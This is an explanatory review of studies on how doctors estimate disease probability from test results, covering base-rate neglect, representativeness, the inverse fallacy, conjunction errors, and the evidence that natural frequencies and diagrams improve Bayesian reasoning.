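Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, asked surgeons to choose between statements because a doctor can understand how a test should change an opinion without being able to do the sum. Each of the eight vignettes had four responses, which the researchers had ranked from 1 (least Bayesian) to 4 (most Bayesian). Of the 153 surgeons who took part, 142 answered at least one vignette. The median score was 3.0. Surgeons chose the most Bayesian response 29 per cent of the time and the least Bayesian 9 per cent, and none chose the most Bayesian response in all eight vignettes.

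One vignette closely resembles the earlier surveys. A patient has wrist pain after a fall, and the surgeon puts the probability of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, at about 5 per cent. A CT scan with a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 75 per cent then shows a possible fracture. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.25 = 3.4, which raises the probability to about 15 per cent. Only 11 per cent of the surgeons chose this answer, while 35 per cent preferred to rely wholly or mainly on the scan. Parisien and colleagues calculate that among 100 such patients about 28 would have a positive scan, and roughly 24 of those would have no fracture, so a surgeon who trusted the scan would immobilise many healthy wrists.

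The remaining 54 per cent chose the statement that a positive scan makes a fracture more probable but not certain. This statement ranked only third because it gives no figure, but it is true, and a surgeon who knew Bayes' theorem well could have agreed with it. The 11 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many surgeons understood the case, and the 35 per cent is better evidence of a mistake.

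In another vignette, the situation is reversed. The surgeon is 99 per cent sure that a bone is necrotic (dead), but a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 95 per cent comes back negative. The odds of necrosis fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, so the probability is still 84 per cent. Only 28 per cent of the surgeons called it high, while half called it moderate and 23 per cent thought necrosis improbable. The surgeons again gave the test too much weight, but this time it led them to underestimate the probability of disease.

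Surgeons did better when the vignette drew attention to the patients' histories. In one vignette, identical twins had identical knee scans, but one had hurt his or her knee playing soccer three days earlier, while the other, an office worker, had felt the knee worsen over months. Half of the surgeons chose the most Bayesian response, that the same scan should lead to different diagnoses. Parisien and colleagues suspect that the contrast between the twins pointed surgeons to the answer.

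Surgeons' answers to one vignette only weakly predicted their answers to another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items in a questionnaire agree and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.43, compared with 0.82 for Hefter's eight problems. Surgeons may adapt their reasoning to the case, or the vignettes may not all measure the same thing. There is good reason to suspect the vignettes, because one was about whether two surgeons who disagreed about a slow-healing fracture could both be legitimately right, and its scoring gave the lowest rank to the view that there is an objective truth about whether the bone has healed. A Bayesian can hold that view and use probability only to express uncertainty about whether the bone has healed.

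### What these surveys can establish

These studies mostly used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to reach. The surgeons belonged to a research network, and three-quarters of them taught, so Parisien and colleagues think their results overstate how well the profession does. Hefter's participants volunteered and may have liked statistics more than most. If the samples are biased in the way the researchers suspect, doctors in general would do worse. As with Eddy's survey, none of the percentages can be applied to the whole profession.

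Scoring can exaggerate the errors. In Hefter's first four problems, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the result of Bayes' theorem, apart from small rounding errors. If the right answer is 2 per cent, a doctor who says 6 per cent understands that the disease is unlikely and would give a patient sensible advice, but is marked wrong just like a doctor who says 95 per cent. Multiple-choice problems avoid this but let participants guess. On Hefter's four multiple-choice problems, about 74 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with the 75 per cent expected from pure guessing.

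The conditions also differed from those of a clinic. Hefter et al. and Lakhlifi et al. told participants to work without outside help, although a careful doctor would look for help with an unfamiliar test. But the surveys made the task easier by supplying the pretest probability, which is difficult to estimate. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports that practitioners who have to estimate it themselves tend to set it too high.

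Experience has no consistent effect on performance. In Berwick's study, practising physicians did worse the longer they had been out of medical school, while in Hefter's, specialists did better than residents. Among the musculoskeletal surgeons, years in practice made no measurable difference. Results were also mixed across the studies that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, although in two of them, including Berwick's, doctors with research experience did better.

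The share of correct answers, by contrast, stayed low from 1978 to 2026, across different wordings, diseases and countries. Doctors also keep overestimating the probability of disease after a positive result, partly because of the problems chosen. Most of the surveys described a rare disease or an imperfect test. When the right answer is 2 per cent, there is almost no room to guess too low, so even random errors would mostly be overestimates. The surgeons' necrosis vignette is useful because it left plenty of room to guess too low, and many surgeons did. Doctors who gave too little weight to the pretest probability would make both kinds of error.

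## Judging by resemblance: representativeness and the neglect of prevalence

Representativeness would explain why doctors give the pretest probability too little weight. A doctor who uses this heuristic compares the patient's findings with a mental picture of the disease and reports the closeness of the match as a probability. The comparison leaves out prevalence, so the doctor can neglect it without meaning to.

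Suppose nine in ten people with a rare disease have a combination of fever, rash and joint pain, compared with two in ten people with a common disease. Among 10,000 patients, 10 have the rare disease and 500 have the common one. The combination appears in 9 patients with the rare disease and 100 with the common one. It fits the rare disease much better, but a patient who has it is about 11 times as likely to have the common disease as the rare one.

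Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the heuristic with Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail. People ranked his possible occupations by probability in exactly the same order as they ranked them by how closely he fitted the stereotype of each. Steve sounds like a librarian, but there are many more farmers than librarians, which should raise the estimated probability that he is a farmer.

Resemblance is often a fair guide to probability, because typical things are usually common. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave an example in which people judged the more representative behaviour to be the less common one. In one group, 65 per cent thought that divorcing more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. In another group, 83 per cent said that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that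 often. Multiple divorce seems typical because people believe it is more frequent among actresses than among other women, even though few actresses have done it. A picture of a disease can mislead in the same way if it consists of the features that best distinguish the disease from others.

It is less obvious how a test result could resemble a disease, since a positive mammogram is a single fact with no features to compare. The 1983 paper allowed for such cases by counting an outcome as representative of whatever tends to produce it. Cancer tends to produce positive mammograms, so a positive mammogram is representative of cancer. This lets the theory cover test results, but it also makes resemblance hard to tell apart from the test's sensitivity.

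### Engineers and lawyers

The classic evidence that people neglect base rates when they judge by resemblance comes from outside medicine. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. The experimenters told some participants that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse.

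The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how far their answers should have differed. A sketch has the same likelihood ratio whichever group it comes from, so the ratio cancels out and only the starting odds matter:

(70 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) = (7 ÷ 3)² = 5.44

The odds that a sketch describes an engineer should therefore be 5.44 times as high in the group with 70 engineers, whatever the sketch contains. If a sketch is three times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer, the right answers are 88 per cent for that group and 56 per cent for the other. Participants gave essentially the same answers in both conditions.

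Participants understood the base rates. Without a sketch, they correctly put the probability at 70 per cent in one condition and 30 per cent in the other. But they abandoned these figures even when given a useless sketch of "Dick", a married man of 30 with no children, who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The description favours neither profession, so their answers should have stayed at 70 and 30 per cent, yet they said 50 per cent in both conditions.

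Representativeness explains this, since Dick resembles an engineer and a lawyer equally. Some participants may have said 50 per cent to mean that they could not tell, or may have assumed that nobody would give them a sketch without a reason. Those explanations could account for the answers about Dick, but not for those about the other sketches, which gave participants useful information and still produced the same answers in both conditions.

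Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment with doctors, reported in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*. They randomly assigned 55 residents to different versions of four vignettes. Some versions included extra findings that were typical of a particular disease but did not help distinguish it from the alternatives. Such findings have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should leave the probability unchanged. Yet the odds that a resident would diagnose the disease were 2.83 times as high when these findings were included. If 40 per cent of residents would have made the diagnosis without the extra findings, 65 per cent would make it with them.

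All the residents had some exposure to Bayesian reasoning, so this is good evidence that resemblance influences even doctors who know something about that approach. It is weaker evidence that doctors neglect prevalence, because Phang and colleagues varied the patients' findings but not how common the disease was. A resident could have started with a sensible pretest probability and then given too much weight to a typical finding.

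### The inverse fallacy as a rival explanation

When a problem states a test's sensitivity, a doctor can go wrong without judging resemblance, by mistaking the sensitivity for the answer. This error is known as the inverse fallacy. Researchers have also given it other names, including the confusion hypothesis, the conversion error and the Fisherian algorithm, according to *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*.

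Anyone who commits the inverse fallacy also leaves out the prevalence, so Hefter and colleagues reasonably call the two errors "intertwined". The false-positive rate separates them. A doctor who neglects only the prevalence, and in effect treats disease and no disease as equally likely, still weighs the sensitivity against the false-positive rate. A doctor who commits the inverse fallacy uses neither the prevalence nor the false-positive rate. After a positive result, their answers are:

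base-rate neglect: sensitivity ÷ (sensitivity + false-positive rate)

inverse fallacy: sensitivity

With Eddy's numbers, neglecting the base rate gives an estimate of 0.792 ÷ (0.792 + 0.096), or 89 per cent. The inverse fallacy gives 79 per cent, which is closer to the physicians' estimate of about 75 per cent. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, makes the same comparison with the rounded version of the problem and concludes that the inverse fallacy fits the data well.

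Neglecting the prevalence and inverting the false-positive rate give the same answer whenever the sensitivity equals the specificity, and in many problems the two are nearly equal. Both errors lead to 95 per cent on the Harvard question of Casscells and colleagues, so we can't tell which one people made when they gave that popular answer.

A test whose sensitivity and specificity are very different would be more useful. Hefter and colleagues cite an example from Germany's public health institute, a rapid Covid-19 test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent.

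| Problem | Correct answer | Base-rate neglect | Inverse fallacy | Doctors' typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy's mammogram | 7.7% | 89% | 79% | About 75% |
| Harvard question | About 2% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Covid-19 test, prevalence 0.05% | 2.0% | 98% | 80% | – |
| Covid-19 test, prevalence 10% | 81.6% | 98% | 80% | – |

At a prevalence of 10 per cent, a doctor who merely repeated the test's sensitivity would be almost exactly right. An experimenter who used only that version of the problem would think the doctor understood the test.

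In the comparison on Eddy's numbers, the figure of 89 per cent follows only if people who ignore the prevalence replace it with 50 per cent. Mandel points out that the base rate printed in a problem need not be the probability a person had in mind beforehand, and finds it ironic that believers in base-rate neglect have treated it as though it were. Physicians who disregarded Eddy's 1 per cent could have substituted some other figure and reached almost any answer. The inverse fallacy makes a definite prediction, and the physicians' answers were fairly close to it, so they support the inverse fallacy more strongly than base-rate neglect.

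Asking physicians also for the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram does not have cancer would help to show whether they neglect the prevalence or invert the conditional probabilities. On Eddy's numbers, a physician who neglected the prevalence would put the chance of cancer at 89 per cent and the chance of no cancer at 11 per cent, which add up to 100. A physician who inverted the probabilities would give the test's true-positive and false-positive rates, 79 per cent and 9.6 per cent, which add up to only 89.

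Mandel and a colleague ran a test of this kind, though not with doctors. They kept the base rates constant, so differences in prevalence could not explain why people made different errors on different problems. According to *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, people's two answers added up to less than 100 per cent when the inverse probabilities did, and to more than 100 when the inverse probabilities did, a pattern that base-rate neglect does not predict.

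Researchers could also classify each wrong answer by how the person reached it, but *An Eye-Tracking Study of Statistical Reasoning With Tree Diagrams* notes that only a few studies have done so. In one such analysis, cited in *Processing Probability Information in Nonnumerical Settings*, most participants failed to use all the information they had, which fits both explanations. But Johnson and Tubau conclude from this literature that the typical mistakes change with the format of the question, and that people often answer with the base rate alone. On Eddy's problem, that answer would be 1 per cent. This error is the opposite of neglecting prevalence, and neither representativeness nor the inverse fallacy can account for it.

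Mandel notes that the share of correct answers to the mammogram problem more than doubled when the numbers were given as counts of people. A positive mammogram resembles cancer equally well in either format, so people who judged by resemblance should not have improved. The counts may have prompted some of them to calculate instead, but if so, they can't have relied on resemblance very firmly.

### Internists and the conjunction rule

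The best evidence that doctors judge by resemblance comes from a problem with no test, percentages or prevalence. It depends on the *conjunction rule*, under which two things together can't be more probable than either alone. If 20 of 1,000 patients have partial paralysis, at most 20 have both partial paralysis and breathlessness. Ranking the combination as more probable than one of its parts is the *conjunction fallacy*.

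Tversky and Kahneman gave problems of this kind to 103 internists, 37 taking a postgraduate course at Harvard and 66 with admitting privileges at the New England Medical Center. In one problem, a woman of 55 had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) ten days after a gallbladder operation. The internists ranked six possibilities by how likely she was to experience them. One was partial paralysis, which is very untypical of an embolism. Another was partial paralysis together with breathlessness, a typical symptom.

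Each internist worked through five problems. In some, the list contained only the untypical symptom or only the combination, and in the others it contained both. When both were listed, between 73 and 100 per cent of the internists ranked the combination as more probable than the untypical symptom, depending on the problem, with an average of 91 per cent. Seeing the two together made no real difference to how they were ranked. With 1 as the most probable, the combination had an average rank of 2.7 when both were listed and 2.8 when only one was, while the untypical symptom averaged 4.6 and 4.3.

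Tversky and Kahneman also measured resemblance separately, which none of the surveys about test results did. They asked 32 other physicians to rank the same symptoms by how representative they were of the patient's condition. The average rankings by representativeness and by probability had a correlation above 0.95 in all five problems. The correlation alone would prove little, since typical symptoms of an embolism are more common than untypical ones. But a combination of two symptoms can't be more probable than either symptom alone, even if it is more representative, and the internists' probability judgements for the combinations followed representativeness.

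Doctors also made this error in more recent studies, at somewhat lower rates. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, 69 per cent of the residents committed the fallacy on a clinical problem.

People may average the two probabilities, which would explain some of these errors without resemblance, but not all of them. If a doctor thinks breathlessness very likely and paralysis very unlikely, the average will be higher than the probability of paralysis, but it can't be higher than both probabilities. Crupi, Elia and colleagues (2018), in *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians' Probability Judgment*, found that many physicians judged a combination to be more probable than either part, in problems about both diagnosis and prognosis. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, put the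 share who did this at 62 per cent in one survey and 49 per cent in another.

Crupi and colleagues think that physicians judge how strongly a sign and a condition support each other, and give that as the probability. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes an experiment that separates support from probability. Participants learned that someone had a degree in violin performance, and judged whether this person was most likely to be an expert mountaineer, a mountaineer who gives music lessons, or a mountaineer who owns an umbrella. People consider owning an umbrella more probable than giving music lessons, but a violin degree supports giving music lessons more strongly. Of the participants who committed the conjunction fallacy by choosing either of the last two options, 83 per cent chose the music lessons.

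A common measure of support is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Other researchers had already proposed the same formula as an exact definition of representativeness, in reply to critics who found the original idea too vague to predict when errors would occur. On this definition, judging by resemblance would lead to neglect of prevalence because the likelihood ratio is only what the evidence contributes to the posttest odds, and a person who reports it as the whole answer leaves out the pretest odds.

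### Objections to the conjunction problems

Many critics have suspected that people who commit the conjunction fallacy merely understand the question differently. *From is to ought, and back* lists several possibilities. Readers who see "paralysis" next to "breathlessness and paralysis" may take the single symptom to mean paralysis without breathlessness. They may read "and" as "or", or take the combination to mean breathlessness in a patient who already has paralysis. They may also understand "probable" more loosely than a mathematician does. On any of these readings, the internists' ranking could be correct.

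Tversky and Kahneman had prepared for the possibility that physicians would read a single symptom as the patient's only symptom. Their instructions mentioned that the patient could experience more than one of the conditions, and afterwards they asked 62 of the physicians how they had read an option that named only one symptom. Sixty said they had taken it to be among the patient's symptoms, and two said they had taken it to be the only one. Answers given afterwards may not reflect what people thought at the time, but 24 other physicians, mostly residents, discussed their own errors on the same questionnaire as a group. Most seemed surprised and dismayed, and they did not defend their answers, as they easily could have if they had simply read the question differently.

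Researchers have tested the other readings mainly on people who are not doctors. Some asked participants to bet real money, so that "probable" could not mean "plausible", and reminded them that the bet would pay only if both events happened. Others added the option "the first but not the second", so that participants had no reason to read the single statement that way. According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, these precautions lowered the error rate, but most participants still committed the fallacy. Misreading probably inflated the internists' 91 per cent, but is unlikely to account for most of it.

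Another explanation, the inverse fallacy, is harder to rule out. The internists may have judged the probability of an embolism given the symptoms, when the question asked for the probability of the symptoms given an embolism. Doctors spend much of their time reasoning from symptoms to diseases, so this would be a natural mistake. An embolism may well be more likely in a patient with breathlessness and partial paralysis than in one with partial paralysis alone, so the ranking would make sense if the internists had misread the question this way.

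Tversky and Kahneman replied to this reading with a problem about tennis. They asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg, then the Wimbledon champion, reached the next year's final. Of these, 72 per cent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Judging the probability that Borg reached the final given its result would make no sense here. The problem therefore shows that people can commit the fallacy without inverting the conditional probability, but the internists may still have inverted it.

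Doctors also break the conjunction rule when resemblance plays no obvious part. Arkes and colleagues began their research after a child died of injuries from a prolonged labour, following counselling that had misjudged the probabilities in this way. They asked obstetricians about a baby whose brow was coming first. For a vaginal delivery, the baby would have to turn to a better position and then be delivered successfully from it. They asked lung specialists how likely a biopsy was to reveal cancer, which requires both that a nodule is cancerous and that the biopsy detects it. Of 215 physicians, 78 per cent rated the whole sequence at least as probable as one of its steps.

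This count is somewhat stricter than the one in the 1983 study, because a tie usually counted as an error. But the physicians also overestimated by a wide margin. In the three surveys, their estimates for the whole sequence averaged 13 to 20 percentage points above the product of their own estimates for the steps. Asking for the steps first, which should have made the multiplication easier, did not significantly reduce the share of obstetricians who made the error. Only one physician gave the exact product.

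Arkes and colleagues argue that representativeness does not apply to these cases, since neither step is untypical and every step has to occur. They suggest that many physicians do not know the multiplication rule or do not recognise when to use it. If so, the conjunction fallacy can result from poor arithmetic and does not by itself prove judgement by resemblance. The evidence for judgement by resemblance is stronger for the internists, because a separate group's ratings of resemblance matched their answers.

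### How much of the neglect resemblance explains

Representativeness best explains doctors' judgements when they have a description to match against a disease. The added findings swayed the residents despite carrying no information, and the internists ranked by resemblance even when this was illogical. Doctors who judge this way would be expected to give prevalence too little weight, as participants in the engineer and lawyer experiment did. This is an extrapolation, however, because those participants were not doctors, the internists' problems did not involve prevalence, and the residents' vignettes did not vary it.

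The theory adds much less for test results. If representativeness means the likelihood ratio, a positive mammogram in Eddy's problem has a ratio of 8.25. Someone who took this as the final odds of cancer would estimate a probability of 89 per cent, which is higher than the physicians' answer. If representativeness means the tendency of cancer to produce a positive mammogram, the theory predicts 79 per cent. This fits better, but the inverse fallacy, misreading the sensitivity as the probability of cancer, predicts the same figure, so the two explanations are indistinguishable in Eddy's survey.

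Neither explanation fits every doctor. In the vignette about dead bone, surgeons who completely ignored the pretest probability or committed the inverse fallacy would have put the probability of necrosis at 5 per cent after the negative test. Yet only 23 per cent of the surgeons called necrosis improbable, so many of them seem to have given the pretest probability some weight, though too little.

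Representativeness is therefore a plausible reason for neglecting prevalence when doctors judge from a clinical picture, but probably a minor one when they work from printed figures for a test's accuracy. The inverse fallacy is a simpler explanation for the most common high answers when doctors work from such figures. Resemblance may still help explain why that fallacy is so tempting, because doctors expect a patient with the disease to test positive.

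## Percentages or counts: the dispute over what the errors show

Doctors can mistake the sensitivity for the answer only if the problem states it, and a problem can be written without it. In 1995 Gigerenzer and his fellow psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage argued that people go wrong largely because problems like Eddy's use percentages. They recommended *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people from one population, such as 79 of 100. If they were right, the errors in the surveys were due as much to the percentages as to the doctors' reasoning.

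### Eddy's problem in counts

Among 10,000 women like Eddy's patient, 100 have breast cancer, and 79 of those 100 test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So 79 of the roughly 1,029 women with a positive mammogram, or 7.7 per cent, have cancer.

With percentages, the doctor has to subtract the prevalence from 100 per cent, multiply the prevalence by the sensitivity, multiply the remainder by the false-positive rate, add the two products, and divide the first product by the sum. With counts, the doctor adds 79 to 950 and divides 79 by the total. Whoever wrote the problem has already done the subtraction and both multiplications. The doctor can also ignore the prevalence, since the other counts already reflect it.

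This works only if the counts come from a single group. "7,920 of every 10,000 women with cancer test positive, and so do 960 of every 10,000 women without it" also uses whole numbers, but it only restates Eddy's percentages. Dividing 7,920 by the sum of the two counts gives 89 per cent, the same answer as neglecting the base rate. According to Johnson and Tubau, researchers on both sides of the later debate accept that such counts are hardly better than percentages. When a review favoured natural frequencies and a journal article published the same year reported the opposite, Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies*, attributed the disagreement to differing definitions.

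Gigerenzer and Hoffrage first tested their idea on students in Salzburg, using 15 problems, including Eddy's. The students answered 16 per cent of the problems correctly with percentages and 46 per cent with counts, and they did better with counts on every problem. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby then rewrote the Harvard question of Casscells and colleagues in counts, and 72 per cent of their participants answered correctly, compared with 18 per cent at Harvard. That comparison overstates the effect of counts, because the new version also removed ambiguities in the original by stating that the test detects every case, explaining what a false positive is and specifying that the people tested were chosen by lottery.

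### Forty-eight physicians

*How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) gives a full account of their main study of doctors, first published as *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998). An interviewer visited 51 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, who had practised for 14 years on average. Three gave no estimates, including a professor who called statistical information "one big lie". The other 48 each worked through four problems, about breast cancer, colorectal cancer, an inherited metabolic disorder and an inflammatory disease of the spine.

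Each physician received two problems in percentages and two in counts. The researchers varied the order of the formats and which problems appeared in each, so 24 physicians answered each problem in each format. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 percentage points of the right figure and the physician's notes or explanation showed sound reasoning.

The physicians solved 10 per cent of the problems stated in percentages and 46 per cent of those stated in counts. The improvement was more than fivefold for the two cancers and twofold for the metabolic disorder. On the colorectal problem, 16 of the 24 physicians given counts found the right answer of about 1 in 20, while the answers of the 24 given percentages ranged from 1 to 99 per cent (*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*). The physicians spent about a quarter more time on the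 problems stated in percentages.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe one physician, a 59-year-old clinic director whom they call "Dr. Average". On the mammogram problem, he added the false-positive rate to the sensitivity, got 90 per cent and suggested that the interviewer test his daughter, a medical student. On the colorectal problem, which was in counts, he remarked on how easy it was and correctly answered 15 out of 315. He also solved his other problem in counts, which made his performance rather better than average.

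The interviewer asked the physicians to write down their working, which makes this study more informative than Eddy's survey. The table classifies the 96 answers in each format.

| How the physician reached the answer | Percentages | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 10 | 44 |
| Gave the sensitivity | 18 | 5 |
| Subtracted the false-positive rate from the sensitivity | 20 | 5 |
| Subtracted the false-positive rate from 100 per cent | 4 | 1 |
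| Gave the prevalence | 1 | 15 |
| Gave the share of all people who test positive | 0 | 9 |
| Other methods | 14 | 4 |
| Unclear | 29 | 13 |

The inverse fallacy was common with percentages, but subtracting the false-positive rate from the sensitivity was just as common. On Eddy's numbers, the subtraction gives 70 per cent and the inverse fallacy 79. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer report that Eddy's 95 physicians answered between 70 and 80 per cent, so his group may have contained people who made either mistake. (Eddy himself proposed that most of them had confused the sensitivity with the positive predictive value.)

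Some theorists have used the same subtraction to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, so the mistake recalls Crupi and colleagues' suggestion that physicians report this support when asked for a probability. But a physician who writes down a subtraction is attempting a calculation, and may have guessed at the formula. Only 38 per cent of the physicians used the same method on both of their problems in percentages, whereas 70 per cent did so with counts. If a single heuristic or a firm misconception had produced the errors, the physicians should have been more consistent.

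Counts also changed the direction of the errors. Physicians' wrong answers with counts were often the prevalence, which is usually too low, while their wrong answers with percentages tended to be far too high. The errors were also smaller with counts, averaging 29 percentage points instead of 51.

In another study, on HIV tests, one of the researchers visited 20 German public health centres as a low-risk client, took 20 tests and asked the counsellors what a positive result would mean. Fifteen said that infection would be 99.9 or 100 per cent certain. One counsellor put the prevalence at 0.1 per cent and both the sensitivity and the specificity at 99.9 per cent, and concluded that a positive result would be 99.9 per cent certain. On those figures, one of 1,000 such clients is infected and tests positive, and one of the other 999 also tests positive, so the chance of infection after a positive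 result is 50 per cent. No counsellor used counts. The counsellors chose their own words, so their mistakes are hard to blame on an experimenter's phrasing, though they had presumably learned the figures as percentages.

### Gynaecologists and the average participant

In 2007, Gigerenzer tested 160 gynaecologists on the mammogram problem and found the same confusion. He reports that in one group of 150, the share who understood the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram rose from 21 per cent before a one-hour lecture on counts to 87 per cent afterwards. This is a larger improvement than in the study of 48 physicians, but the gynaecologists had an hour's teaching as well as a new format. Gigerenzer mentions no comparison group, so some of the gynaecologists might have improved as much after a good lecture on Bayes' theorem.

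Most people do much worse than this. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published a meta-analysis of 35 articles about laypeople, students and professionals. On average, 4 per cent of participants solved problems stated in percentages and 24 per cent solved problems stated in counts, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Counts helped, but about three in four people still failed.

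Some participants failed because they did not use the counts they were given. Weber and colleagues found that many converted the counts back into probabilities and then had to do the longer calculation. They suspect that schooling is the cause, since German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities and may not regard counts as proper mathematics. A familiar method can also keep people from noticing an easier one. In a well-known 1942 experiment, people learned a roundabout way of measuring out water with three jars, and most kept using it when a much simpler way would have worked.

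### Why counts help

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer attributed the benefit to a shorter calculation and to minds that seem to be suited to counts, because people and animals have always learned how often things happen by meeting one case after another. Mathematical probability dates only from the 17th century, and percentages became common after the French Revolution. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer offered this evolutionary explanation as speculation. Cosmides and Tooby made a bolder claim, that evolution has equipped the mind with a specialised mechanism that works automatically on things it can count but cannot handle the probability of a single event.

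The main rival to the evolutionary explanation is the *nested-sets hypothesis*, which holds that counts help because they make the subgroups visible. The 79 women with cancer and a positive mammogram are plainly among the 1,029 with a positive mammogram. On this view, anything that makes this relation clear should help, with or without counts. Johnson and Tubau trace the idea to Tversky and Kahneman, who founded the heuristics programme.

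An experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer comes close to separating the two explanations. They gave 87 medical students and nine interns the physicians' four problems, but sometimes replaced the usual three figures with two that were already combined. With Eddy's numbers, the combined version in percentages would state that 0.79 per cent of women have cancer and a positive mammogram, and that 10.3 per cent have a positive mammogram, so the participant would only have to divide the first figure by the second. With the usual three figures, participants solved 18 per cent of the problems when they were stated in percentages and 57 per cent when they were stated in counts. With the combined figures, they solved 50 and 68 per cent.

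Combining the figures therefore raised the success rate by 32 percentage points without using counts, and cut the advantage of counts from 39 points to 18. Much of the benefit of counts must come from the easier calculation and the clearer subgroups. The remaining advantage was larger among the Salzburg students, who solved 28 per cent of the combined problems in percentages and 50 per cent in counts. Neither result fits the claim that people can reason about probabilities only when they have something to count.

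Counts help little if the total number of positive results is left out. Brose and colleagues showed 109 members of the public videos in which a doctor explained a test, always using counts. In some videos, the doctor gave the true positives and false positives separately, as in the thyroid example of 20 and 110 patients, and only 10 per cent of viewers worked out that 20 of the 130 patients with a suspicious scan had cancer. When the doctor stated the total of 130, 72 per cent of answers were correct. The viewers had to remember the figures from a single viewing, which probably made the addition harder than it would be on paper.

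If the mind processed counts automatically, counts should help people who are poor at arithmetic at least as much as people who are good at it. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that among 342 college students, counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, found that differences in how people think predicted their success, as one would expect if people have to work out the subgroups deliberately. By contrast, the six of the 48 German physicians who complained that they could not deal with numbers did as well as their colleagues when given counts. But six people solving two problems each is very little evidence, and doctors who say they are bad at mathematics may still be better at it than many college students.

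### Trees, tables and training

If it matters that subgroups are visible, a diagram should help too. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* tested this on 111 medical students, with one problem in each of four versions. A tree diagram splits the population into people with and without the disease, then splits each group by test result.

| | Text | Tree diagram |
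|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 6% correct | 22% correct |
| Counts | 42% correct | 60% correct |

The tree helped about equally in both formats, adding 16 points with percentages and 18 with counts. Changing the format made a bigger difference than adding a tree. The median correct answer took just under three minutes with a tree of counts and ten minutes with percentages in text, though only a handful of students solved that version. On harder problems, with two tests for the same disease, trees of counts helped medical students but trees of percentages did not (*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*).

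Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, ran a much larger trial with 874 doctors, most of them in Britain. Each read about a patient with a 50 per cent pretest probability of an invented disease and a positive result on a test with a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. The text also stated the likelihood ratio, 6. Odds of 1 to 1 therefore become 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86 per cent. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to read only the text and gave the others one of three diagrams as well:

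| Doctors received | Correct | Would treat the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12% | 56% |
| Text and a nomogram, a chart for converting pretest to posttest probability with a ruler | 26% | 58% |
| Text and a graph of posttest against pretest probability | 40% | 65% |
| Text and a tree of counts | 35% | 64% |

The graph contains no counts, yet doctors given it did at least as well as those given the tree. This is consistent with the view that doctors need help with the calculation, in whatever form. Of the doctors given the tree, 84 per cent correctly reported that 300 of the patients who tested positive had the disease, but far fewer then divided 300 by 350, the total number who tested positive.

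The errors in this trial are also hard to explain by neglect of prevalence alone. Disease and health were equally likely, so a doctor who ignored the pretest probability and assumed even odds would have got the right answer. Yet only 12 per cent of the doctors with text alone were correct. The inverse fallacy gives 60 per cent on these figures, and subtracting the false-positive rate from the sensitivity gives 50, so both would lead doctors to underestimate the probability of disease. Such errors could affect treatment, since the doctors who chose not to treat put the probability at 54 per cent on average, while those who chose to treat put it at 81.

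Medical teachers usually prefer the 2 × 2 table to the tree. Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining computation of predictive values*, found no difference between the two when they randomly assigned 184 people in Hamburg, mostly students and none of them in medicine, to learn from one or the other. In the training session, 58 per cent of the table group and 59 per cent of the tree group solved at least four of five problems. Four weeks later, the figures had fallen to 27 and 26 per cent of those who returned.

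Other studies found more lasting results. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a computer tutorial that taught one group to convert percentages into counts and another to use Bayes' theorem. Five weeks later, the median participant solved 90 per cent of the problems in the counts group and 15 per cent in the theorem group. In a classroom version for medical students, almost three times as many benefited from learning counts as from learning the theorem when tested two months later.

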